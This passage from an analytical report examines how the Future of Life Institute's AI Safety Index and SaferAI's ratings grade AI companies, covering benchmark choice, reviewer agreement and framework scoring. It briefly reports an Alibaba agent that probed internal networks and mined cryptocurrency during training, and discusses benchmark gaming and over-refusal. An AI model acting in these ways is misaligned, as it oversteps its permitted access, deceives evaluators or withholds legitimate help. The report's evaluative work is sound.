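| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.34 | Joint 8th |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.14 | Joint 6th |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.00 | Joint 8th |

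Leaving information sharing out of the calculation lowers every company's score but doesn't change the order of the rebuilt scores. Alibaba Cloud is ahead of Z.ai in both rebuilt columns only because of rounding.

The published scores allow a more precise check. OpenAI's six domain scores must add up to about 6 × 2.28 = 13.68. Its B- in one domain is worth between 2.7 and 3.0, so the other five add up to between 10.68 and 10.98 and average between 2.14 and 2.20. The same calculation for all nine companies reproduces the published order, except that it can't determine whether Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud ranks higher. Google DeepMind is the only company whose grade is certain to drop, from C to C-. Meta's might drop from D+ to D.

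So the signatures and questionnaires barely affect the ranking. Disclosure may still influence it considerably, because removing one domain leaves plenty of disclosure in the others. The safety frameworks domain, for instance, consists entirely of judgements about published documents. Meta stays fourth when that domain is removed too, but its risk assessment and governance grades still depend heavily on what it has written down or told the institute.

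Ranking the companies by their current harms grade alone makes more difference. Meta falls from fourth to joint sixth with a D-, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each get a C-. If that grade measured actual harm, this would be strong evidence that the overall index overrates Meta.

### Why current harms is a mixed measure

All four benchmark entries for Meta's flagship model, Muse Spark, read "Not available", so Meta's D- must rest on the other five indicators. The published comments focus on child safety. A New Mexico jury had found Meta liable for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children, and ordered $375 million in penalties. The case concerned Meta's platforms generally, and the company had tried to keep AI chatbots out of the trial. Z.ai had benchmark results and a single incident entry, about excessive data collection, so the two companies' grades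 are based on different kinds of evidence.

Besides outcomes, the domain's nine indicators include several practices that might prevent or cause harm, such as watermarking, protection against the removal of safeguards, default privacy settings and military contracts.

The benchmarks at least don't depend on companies' own reporting. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks. The institute instead takes its figures from leaderboards that outside researchers run.

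But a company can raise its model's score on a public benchmark by training the model on the published test prompts, or close imitations, paired with answers that score well. The model's response to a differently worded request may stay the same. In Winter 2025 one reviewer warned the Future of Life Institute that benchmarks are narrow and "sometimes gamed". The published evidence doesn't show that any of the nine companies trained for a benchmark in this way, and a high score alone can't show whether one did.

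Some benchmarks also reward the wrong behaviour. AIR-Bench, one of the two Stanford tests, gives a model credit for refusing prohibited requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Of the eight tested models, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 has the highest score on AIR-Bench, 0.94, and the lowest, 0.46, on XSTest, which checks whether a model can be both helpful and harmless. Refusing too readily would produce this pattern, but it can't fully explain GLM's results, because the model's scores on other refusal tests are mediocre.

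An honestly reported score may still contain errors. Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark averages five tests, including BBQ, a three-option multiple-choice test of social bias. The sheets give Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro a score of 0.00 on BBQ. Random guessing would get about a third right, so the scorer probably failed to parse the model's answers. Gemini's published average of 0.87 is correct only if BBQ is left out, and it would be 0.70 with the zero included. Mistral scored 0.14 on BBQ, also below chance, but its average of 0.67 includes that score. Leaving BBQ out, as the sheet does for Google, would raise Mistral's average to 0.81.

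The institute also uses six benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, partly because their results correlate weakly with general capability. Scores on some supposed safety tests rise as models become more capable, even if nobody has worked on safety. Choosing benchmarks that avoid this problem is sensible, but it doesn't stop a company from training for the tests.

### What reviewers caught and what they let through

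Reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C and xAI an F on current harms, although xAI's benchmark results were at least as good. The two companies had the same scores on HELM Safety, AIR-Bench and TrustLLM, a benchmark of general trustworthiness, and xAI did better on the Center for AI Safety's tests. Reviewers criticised xAI because users had generated sexualised images of real people, including children, with its Grok model, so training a model to do well on the benchmarks would not have prevented the F.

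Reviewers lowered grades for incidents before the index had an indicator for them. Between Summer and Winter 2025, OpenAI's grade for current harms fell from B to C-. In the institute's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) attributed the domain's lower scores "in no small part" to incidents involving ChatGPT. The institute had also replaced two of the domain's tests, so incidents may not explain the whole drop. A fixed checklist with no item for incidents would not have counted them.

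Counting incidents can discourage companies from reporting them, and a panel can correct for that. Alibaba found that an experimental agent called ROME had probed the company's internal networks during training and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Its researchers described the episode in a paper, and reviewers credited Alibaba for having "properly addressed it", so disclosure may not have hurt its grade much. A simple count of incidents would have penalised the company. But reviewers have no figures for harm per user, and a widely used chatbot will lead to more lawsuits than an obscure one of equal quality.

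The panel's criticism did not always lower a grade. Reviewers objected to Anthropic's military work, but its current harms grade rose from C+ to B- in the edition that introduced the military indicator. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind had also all weakened their pledges to pause development. Reviewers condemned this, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet in the safety frameworks domain, which covers such pledges, only Google DeepMind's grade fell, from C+ to C. Anthropic's rose from C+ to B-, Meta's rose from D+ to C-, and OpenAI's stayed at C+. Reviewers may have decided that more detailed frameworks made up for the lost commitments, or they might have given higher grades without the retreat.

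Reviewers also gave credit to companies that have published no framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- in that domain, partly because reviewers recognised their dedicated safety teams. The institute also says that all four companies without frameworks got some credit for signing safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference". According to the sheets, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not sign the Seoul commitments, so reviewers presumably had other pledges in mind. If a company has promised a framework and not written one, its signature should arguably count against it.

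A penalty may also disappear while the practice that caused it continues. In August 2025 Anthropic began training on consumers' conversations by default, and the institute said this contributed to the company's drop from B- to C+ on current harms that winter. By Summer 2026 Anthropic had a B- again, although the default had not changed.

### Mistral's objection

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts such as its own. Mistral releases its models' weights, so businesses that use the models can adapt them and add whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is itself a risk, and that open models are a check on that risk.

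The objection has some basis. One indicator covers whether a company prevents users from removing safeguards through further training, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the weights. In Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute also advised Meta to take "a more cautious stance toward releasing model weights". Reviewers have an indicator for outside testing before release, but none that accounts for anyone being able to test an open model afterwards. However, open models have an advantage on the privacy indicator, because customers can run them on their own machines.

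Releasing model weights explains only a little of Mistral's F, though. With equal weighting, full marks for protecting safeguards would add 0.07 to its score of 0.33 and leave it last. Mistral has no published whistleblowing policy or bug bounty programme, and it has not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul. It could have all of these and still release its weights. Z.ai and DeepSeek also release the weights of their best models, and both scored higher. On AIR-Bench, Z.ai's model got 0.94 and Mistral's 0.40.

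Customers can choose not to add controls, so the behaviour of the model as Mistral releases it still matters. Mistral's openness is also limited, because outsiders can test the finished model but can't inspect its training data. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave the company a zero for disclosure of how it acquires that data, and quoted its statement that it keeps its datasets proprietary. Mistral's point about concentrated power is harder to answer, because the index has no indicator for it.

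### Whether companies responded

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 report also lists ways for companies to "improve future scores with relatively modest effort". By a simple count, 13 of its 19 company-specific suggestions are to publish something or be more transparent. Some also involve substantive work, such as more risk assessment, and publication would let outsiders check it. But a company that wanted a better grade with the least effort would start by publishing documents.

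The overall scores are a poor guide to whether companies took the advice.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not rated | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
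| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then fell by more than half, although the company had no published safety framework in any of the three editions. The rise coincided with the institute's first summaries of Chinese regulation, and reviewers praised practices that Chinese law requires. A company's specific actions are better evidence that it responded to the index than large changes in its score.

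The survey is the clearest case of companies probably acting in response to the index. In December 2025 the institute advised Meta to complete it, and Meta did so for the next edition. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had earned praise for completing it in Winter 2025. Max Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that the companies' participation showed they cared. But the number of responses stayed at five between the last two editions, because Meta joined and xAI dropped out. Over the same period, the number of companies in the index rose from eight to nine.

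Whistleblowing policies changed less. In Summer 2025 only OpenAI had published its full policy, and the institute noted that OpenAI did so after the press revealed restrictive non-disparagement clauses. The institute urged Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to do the same, but a year later only Anthropic among the four had published a policy. That document covers breaches of Anthropic's own safety framework, while a broader policy on violations of law and company standards remains internal. Anthropic had told the institute in the meantime that a public version was coming, which makes it plausible that the institute had some influence.

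Google DeepMind and Meta described their policies in the survey without publishing them in full. That may have been enough to improve a grade, since Google DeepMind's governance grade rose from D to C- in the edition where it first shared details. Anthropic went further but gained no obvious reward. Its governance grade was A- before it published anything and is now B.

New laws are a strong rival explanation. In its 2026 survey answers, Meta said it was developing a channel for reports of "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risks. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses almost the same words in its whistleblower protections. A company would probably have built such a channel to comply with the law, whether or not anyone graded it.

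Bad publicity and changes of management can also affect grades. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after two embarrassing incidents in which someone had changed them without authorisation. Reviewers noticed a shift in Meta's attitude to extreme risks after the company reorganised its AI leadership in 2025. The index probably didn't cause either change, although it rewards both.

The evidence is similar for safety frameworks. In July 2025 the institute advised xAI to improve its draft, and the final version is dated 20 August. The index may have influenced that version, but xAI had already promised a framework at Seoul, and that summer it signed the safety chapter of the EU code, which requires one. For the 2026 edition, the institute itself linked the fuller frameworks from American companies to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

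All five companies with published frameworks are American or, like Google DeepMind, belong to an American company. Z.ai and DeepSeek have received the same advice in three consecutive editions, and Alibaba Cloud in two, but none of them has published a framework. This suggests that bad grades alone are not enough to make a company publish one.

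## How far expert judges agree with one another

Whether the narrow gaps between grades in the AI Safety Index mean anything depends partly on how closely the judges agree with one another. Outsiders can't calculate this because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, but researchers in other fields have measured agreement by giving the same cases to more than one set of judges.

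### Two committees for the same papers

Volunteer experts decide which papers to accept at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits an experiment the two ran as the conference's programme chairs in 2014. They picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each one to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment at the 2021 conference with about five times as many papers.

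| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions expected from a lottery | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |

The committees agreed more often than they would have by accepting the same share of papers at random, but a second committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The 2021 result slightly overstates agreement, because it counts the committees as agreeing on 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%. But many papers were borderline. If disagreements don't count when one committee had marked its decision as borderline, the 2021 rate falls to 16.0%.

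*The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise at ICLR, a similar conference, from ordinary review records. Its simulation of three-reviewer committees matches the 2021 disagreement rate, so the result is probably not unique to NeurIPS.

In 2021, the two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each was unanimous. They agreed less about which papers were best. They chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentation, and only three papers were on both lists. Their agreement on these selections was 8% better than a lottery, compared with 35% better for ordinary acceptance.

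Cortes and Lawrence also divided the variance in reviewers' scores into three parts: the quality that all reviewers see in a paper (1.28), how strict each reviewer is in general (0.24), and each reviewer's particular opinion of each paper (1.27). Strictness explains only about 9% of the variance, while particular opinions explain nearly half.

If those opinions were independent, the average scores from two groups of three reviewers, corrected for each reviewer's strictness, should correlate at about 0.75. The actual correlation between the two committees was 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee discuss the papers, so some of their agreement about quality may come from those discussions.

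Seven years later, the scores of accepted papers had almost no correlation with their citation counts (0.05). Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to be cited more. Citations are a rough measure of a paper's worth, but this suggests that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones. If the same is true of AI safety reviewers, the index's F grades deserve more trust than its distinction between a C and a C+.

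### Grant applications

Grant reviewers have agreed even less. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues re-created the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. The 43 reviewers assessed 25 real applications and showed no agreement about quality in either their scores or their written critiques.

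An investigator quoted in Hamilton (2018), *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, was surprised that each reviewer was consistent in turning weaknesses into a score, but different reviewers did it differently. Two reviewers could therefore find the same faults in an application and still give it different scores. The AI Safety Index is open to the same problem because its reviewers have only a one-line description of each letter grade.

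The team had presented related figures at the NIH (2017), using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.08 for individual reviewers. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels, but it was -0.05 between panels because different panels had settled on different scores.

NIH had eventually funded all of these applications, some immediately and some after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. They were a hard test because reviewers had to separate good applications from very good ones.

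In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) used a larger sample, in which 412 scientists scored 48 proposals that NIH had also eventually funded. Each proposal received about 26 reviews, enough to estimate reliability, here the share of the variation in average scores that comes from consistent differences between proposals. For the overall score, three reviewers gave a reliability of 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers.

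Both figures fit a model in which the noise in one reviewer's scores has 12 times the variance of the real differences between proposals. The average of *n* reviewers then has a reliability of *n*/(*n* + 12). Seven reviewers, the size of the Future of Life Institute's whole panel, would reach 0.37.

But AI companies probably differ far more than these proposals did. If the real differences had ten times the variance and the reviewers were just as noisy, the formula would become 10*n*/(10*n* + 12), which gives 0.71 for three reviewers and 0.85 for seven. A panel might therefore distinguish Anthropic from Mistral quite reliably but not Z.ai from Alibaba Cloud, whose overall scores differ by 0.01.

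Agreement also varies between funders. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites intraclass correlations (another measure on which 1 means perfect agreement) of 0.18 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement among reviewers of European Union research grants, even before they discussed the proposals.

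It is unclear what improves agreement. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They tested whether agreement depended on factors including reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other, and most of the effects they found were small. An index is therefore unlikely to resolve disagreement just by choosing its reviewers more carefully.

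### Safety researchers judging safety research

The closest evidence from AI safety is about judging research proposals. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test of whether AI models can judge these proposals as well as people do. To build it, they first had to find out how much people agree with one another.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four of them independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair of researchers.

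| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Chance alone would give 50% agreement. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, and the 68% for strongly confident researchers comes from only 65 comparisons. Still, that figure suggests that the people who run an index could learn something by asking reviewers how sure they are of each grade.

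Recordings of the discussions showed why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, they had different expectations about how well a technique would generalise or how future AI would behave, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. More time would help with the misreadings but would do less about the other two causes, which could also divide a panel judging a company's plan for controlling superhuman AI.

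For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with those choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance. An index that replaced its panel with these models would have lost many of the judgments that human experts share.

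Experts may agree more about companies than about research proposals. They can check whether a company has published a safety framework, but to judge the value of an unfinished research project they partly have to guess how it will turn out.

### How V-Dem corrects for strict judges

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, has been turning expert opinions into scores for more than a decade. It covers 182 countries and asks about things that nobody can measure directly, such as judicial independence. The project aims for at least five experts on each question for each country and year (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026, *V-Dem Methodology v16*). The experts work alone, choose from a short scale with a written description of each level, and state how confident they are.

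V-Dem combines experts' answers with a statistical model instead of simply averaging them, because experts may use the same scale differently. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about political killings, where one expert's "somewhat" may be another's "mostly". In the model, an expert perceives a country's true level *z* with some error *e*. The expert then reports the level on the scale that *z* + *e* falls into, using personal cut-off points between levels. A strict expert has higher cut-offs, so the same country can get a lower rating.

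The model uses all the ratings to jointly estimate the cut-offs, the true levels and the typical size of each expert's errors. Experts with larger errors have less influence on the result.

This only works if experts rate some of the same cases. Otherwise, a low rating could be due to either a strict expert or a bad government. Few people know several countries well enough to rate them all, although about 600 V-Dem experts have rated more than one. V-Dem therefore also asks experts to rate vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary countries. Everyone who rates a vignette has the same information, so differences in their ratings reflect differences between the experts.

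The same method could work for AI companies. Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge are equally well informed, and each grades a different company. Both also grade the same written description of an imaginary company.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary company | C (2.0) | B (3.0) |
| Company X | C+ (2.3) | not graded |
| Company Y | not graded | B- (2.7) |
| Corrected score | X: 2.8 | Y: 2.2 |

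The letter grades alone put Y ahead of X by 0.4 points. But the strict judge rated X above the imaginary company, and the lenient judge rated Y below it, so X should rank higher. The judges' grades for the imaginary company were one point apart, so the correction adds half a point to the strict judge's grades and subtracts half a point from the lenient judge's. X then leads by 0.6. Splitting the difference evenly is a convention, because the grades for the imaginary company show how far apart the judges are but not whose standard is right.

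The example assumes that the strict judge is equally strict at every grade and that neither judge misread the description. V-Dem makes weaker assumptions. It estimates each cut-off separately, writes vignettes that fall near the different cut-offs, and replaces those that experts rank inconsistently.

When few shared cases link a country's experts to everyone else, there is little data for estimating how strict they are, so the model's corrected score stays close to an ordinary average weighted by confidence. And if AI safety reviewers are like those at NeurIPS, where strictness explained only about 9% of the variation, correcting for it would leave most of their disagreement.

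V-Dem also publishes a range for each score that, according to its model, has a 68% chance of containing the true value. The range is wider where experts disagree or where few of them answered. Anyone can download the individual ratings, but V-Dem keeps the experts' names secret, partly because some governments might punish them. The Future of Life Institute would find it harder to publish individual grades anonymously, because it names its seven reviewers and readers might be able to guess who gave an unusual grade.

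The institute also has too few reviewers to estimate a full model of this kind well. But it would take little extra work to have reviewers grade the same imaginary company in every edition, and readers could then see whether a new panel member was stricter than the person they replaced.

### What averaging can and cannot repair

Adding reviewers soon stops helping much when they share an error. Suppose each reviewer's grade contains a personal error with a standard deviation of 0.6 grade points and a common error with a standard deviation of 0.4. The average of *n* reviewers' grades then has an error with a standard deviation of √(0.4² + 0.6²/*n*).

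| Reviewers | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.40 |

Reviewers could share an error because they all tend to grade low, or because they all believe a company's flattering account of its own tests. In the second case, their grades would be too high but close together, so the panel would look reliable. By contrast, agencies that rate firms' environmental and social conduct often disagree openly.

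High agreement among judges can be misleading. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept the papers with the most references, which would make their decisions consistent but not correct. Forscher and colleagues found that real reviewers agreed most about the applicant's standing as an investigator. They suggest that the reviewers may have counted past grants and publications, which is reliable but not necessarily valid. Reviewers who counted an AI company's published policies would also agree with each other, whether or not the company followed those policies.

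V-Dem has an advantage over AI safety indices because its experts can draw on their own knowledge of a country, and at least three of the five should be citizens or permanent residents. As Coppedge and colleagues point out, even a secretive government can't hide that it held an election. But an AI company can keep a failed safety test secret, and a larger panel would be no more likely to find out about it.

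## SaferAI's ratings: scoring what companies write down

The French non-profit SaferAI explains every score it gives a company's safety framework, so outsiders can check its ratings far more easily than the grades in the AI Safety Index. But the scores describe a document, which a company can change much faster than it can change how it works.

### From 65 criteria to one percentage

The criteria come from a 2025 risk management framework by SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, and colleagues, who adapted practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues group the 65 criteria into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a company finds out what could go wrong. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and which measurements would show that it is nearing that limit. Risk treatment covers the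 safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

Each criterion has a checklist, and the scorer picks one of seven levels: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0 means the framework never mentions the subject, 25% means it covers the subject partially and with few details, 50% means important gaps remain, and 75% means only minor gaps remain. The lowest levels are close together so that scorers can distinguish a bare mention from no mention.

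SaferAI scores a promise that a company "will" do something higher than a statement that it "may", because it thinks a framework should settle what the company will do before a danger arises, so that others can examine the plan. Google DeepMind lost marks this way when it revised its framework in September 2025. The old text said that the company's case for a model's safety "will be updated" through new tests and threat models, while the new text says that it "may be updated if deemed necessary". xAI's final framework of August 2025 dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and says only that xAI may show them unredacted documents. SaferAI had published an earlier round of scores in July 2025, but this did not stop either company from weakening its text.

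One researcher scored three of the four dimensions and a second scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. This process doesn't measure how closely independent raters would agree, because the reviewers started from a colleague's scores and probably tended to stay near them.

### Risk tolerance, worked through

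A company's risk tolerance is the most risk it is willing to accept. SaferAI would like companies to put numbers on both the harm and its probability, for example less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. To meet the easiest of SaferAI's criteria on risk tolerance, a company only has to state a clear tolerance for each type of risk, which can be in words.

| Company | What the framework contains | Score |
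|---|---|---|
| Meta | Catastrophic outcomes to prevent for each type of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | 75% |
| xAI | A limit of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons or cyberattacks, but none for loss of control | 50% |
| Amazon | No explicit tolerance, only capability levels that "could cause severe public safety risks" | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | Capability levels linked to a "heightened risk of severe harm", a phrase it does not define | 10% |

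The appendix shows how the scorer reached Amazon's 25%. Amazon's framework never states a tolerance, so the scorer inferred one from its capability thresholds. One describes a model that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The scorer quotes the thresholds and advises Amazon to state the maximum risk it would accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity. Google DeepMind's framework also has capability thresholds, but it scored lower because it leaves "severe harm" undefined and states that it sets no tolerance for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

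Meta's 75% looks generous, because Meta lists outcomes it wants to prevent without stating how large a chance of them it would accept. On a harder criterion, which requires probabilities, Meta gets 10% for hoping that its framework will encourage research on quantifying risk. OpenAI also gets 10%, for defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI gets 0%, although its framework has figures of the same kind. It is hard to see what justifies the difference, but readers can at least find it and object.

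These details can decide a company's rank. The easy criterion counts for a third of 80% of 35% of one dimension, or 2.3% of the total. Meta's 65-point lead over Google DeepMind on this criterion was therefore worth 1.5 points overall, and Meta finished only one point ahead.

### What the twelve frameworks scored

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
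| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
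| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The median score is 18%. All twelve companies score 0% on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators write about their models, and none scores above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified. The median score for safeguards against loss of control, in which a model escapes its developers' direction, is 6%.

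The percentages are low partly because SaferAI chose demanding criteria. Stelling and colleagues call the criteria aspirational and compare a young industry with ones that have had decades to develop their practices. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies against a different list, 42 policies from a British government paper on AI safety, and its best company met 82% of them. Anthropic's 34% shows how far its framework is from one particular ideal. Unlike 34% in an exam, it is not a failing mark, and it is more useful for comparing frameworks than on its own.

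Even the comparisons are less exact than they look. Different parts of the paper give G42 scores of 10%, 25% and 50% for internal audit. That criterion is worth 2.5% of the total, so using the highest score instead of the lowest raises G42's overall score by one percentage point. The appendix also gives slightly different totals from the main results, including 35% for Anthropic and 22% for Meta. These inconsistencies are probably left over from earlier drafts, but a one-point lead, such as Anthropic's over OpenAI, means little when the scores vary by that much.

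The two companies in first and fourth place have also replaced the documents that SaferAI scored. Anthropic released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, which drops its commitment to pause on its own. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company's main justification for the new version was that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. SaferAI had given the old text 50% on its criterion for pausing, which is worth 3.25% of the total. A zero on that criterion would lower Anthropic's total by 1.6 points, enough to put it behind OpenAI unless the new text scored higher on other criteria. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a "significantly updated and more rigorous" framework in April.

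### A framework made of the best passages

SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 51%, nearly three times the median, if it matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion.

This figure is useful to anyone arguing with a company, because it is harder for the company to call a commitment premature or impractical if a rival has already made it. The combined framework would score 75% in governance, against a median of 20%, but only 28% in risk analysis, against a median of 17%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have not adopted governance practices that banks and nuclear operators have used for years, whereas good methods of analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

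The second half of that argument seems to rest on a mistake. OpenAI scores 28% in risk analysis, and Meta scores higher than OpenAI on risk tolerance, so a framework that combines the best of both must score more than 28%. The appendix gives the combined framework 23% for setting a risk tolerance and 48% for putting it into practice. With SaferAI's weights of 35% and 65%, the risk analysis score is about 39%, which raises the overall score from 51% to about 54%. Companies could therefore gain more from adopting each other's risk analysis practices than the paper implies.

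The calculation also shows how a company could raise its score by changing only what it writes down. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scores 90% on board oversight, and the only evidence the paper quotes is a clause that gives final decisions to the board or its risk management committee. That criterion is worth 2.5% of the total, so it contributes 2.25 points, nearly a quarter of Naver's overall score. Amazon's description of its security measures fills almost three pages, names specific encryption standards, and earns 3.2 points.

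Suppose Google DeepMind added three passages modelled on other companies' frameworks and got the same marks for them.

| Passage | Model | Score before | Score after | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A board committee with the final say | Naver | 0% | 90% | 2.3 |
| A management committee for AI risk | G42 | 0% | 90% | 1.4 |
| Yearly external audits | G42 | 10% | 90% | 2.0 |

Google DeepMind's total would rise from 20% to about 26%, moving it from fifth place to third, whether or not it set up the committees and paid the auditors. If it did both, this would be a real improvement, and SaferAI's detailed advice would deserve some of the credit.

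Stelling and colleagues' results fit this worry. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five leading developers, which they take to be Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. The paper suggests that the leaders may have something to learn from smaller companies, or that smaller companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. The fines in California's SB 53 make empty promises riskier for large developers, but also give them a reason to hedge their commitments with words like "may".

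### What a score for a document leaves out

SaferAI is open about most of these problems. Its criteria don't cover the quality of a process, so a company could score well even if it set clear capability thresholds so high that a dangerous model would pass, or promised outside audits and hired auditors who lack expertise or independence. Such a framework would lose marks for credibility under the rubric by Alaga and colleagues. Stelling and colleagues expect frameworks that do well on their 65 criteria to do well on rubrics of that kind too, but they did not test this.

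The wording of SaferAI's scale obscures this limitation. A score of 90% means that "implementation appears complete, robust, and mature", although the scorers have read only a policy. Journalists can easily repeat the confusion. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) said a score of 100% meant that a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary way. A reader could reasonably take Anthropic's score as a measure of how much Anthropic does to manage risk.

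Because SaferAI takes the texts at face value, its scores may be too low for a company that does a lot for safety but writes little about it. They may be too high for one that makes detailed promises and breaks them, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the evaluation results its framework had promised. SaferAI responds that it chose practices companies ought to document in public. This is a good reason to mark down a thin framework, especially if regulators are going to rely on it, but it doesn't show that the company is less safe.

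### From all documents to one

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, drew on everything a company had published, including research papers and system cards. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024) reported scores for six companies on a scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic came first with 2.2, and xAI got 0. Campos told Chow that xAI had barely published anything on risk management, and hoped it would publish something within six months so that SaferAI could update the grade. xAI has since published a framework and now scores 16%.

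Stelling and colleagues give three reasons why the ratings have since covered only the frameworks. A framework is a standing commitment, while a research paper may describe something the company did once. Large companies publish more, which gave them an advantage. And system cards vary so much in depth, even within one company, that scorers could not treat them consistently.

These reasons are sensible, but the change leaves the ratings almost entirely dependent on promises, because research papers and system cards are among the few public records of what companies have done. For example, a 2022 Anthropic paper described the company's methods for open-ended testing, in which people search a model for unexpected problems. Anthropic's framework does not mention the practice, so the company scores 0% for finding unknown risks. SaferAI could not tell whether the paper described a lasting practice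 or a discontinued experiment. Giving no credit in such cases avoids rewarding abandoned work, but it also gives companies a reason to spend time on the framework instead of on research.

The change also makes it impossible to compare companies' first ratings with their later ones. xAI's rise from 0, for example, reflects both a new document and a new method.

### Conflicts of interest

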